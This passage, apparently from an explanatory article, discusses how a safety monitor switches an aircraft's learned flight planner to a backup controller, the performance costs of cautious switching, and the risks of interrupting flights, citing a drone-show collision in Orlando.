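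The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the aircraft is still within the backup's limits, even if the network could safely go further. The maker could test the backup from thousands of simulated starting states, including steep turns and fast descents, and then check the hardest ones in flight. It could also restrict the planner's tilt near buildings. Switching early and restricting tilt both reduce the performance that the learned planner was chosen for, and a more cautious monitor would interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

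Interrupting a flight can be dangerous too. After the collisions in Orlando, the pilot judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish the show than to pause it, partly because of the steps needed to pause and bring them back. The remaining drones landed without further incident, but this does not prove that pausing would have been worse. For the cargo aircraft, the maker would have to work out in advance which backup action is safe at each point of the route, because a hover that is safe above a river may block another aircraft's path near a landing site.
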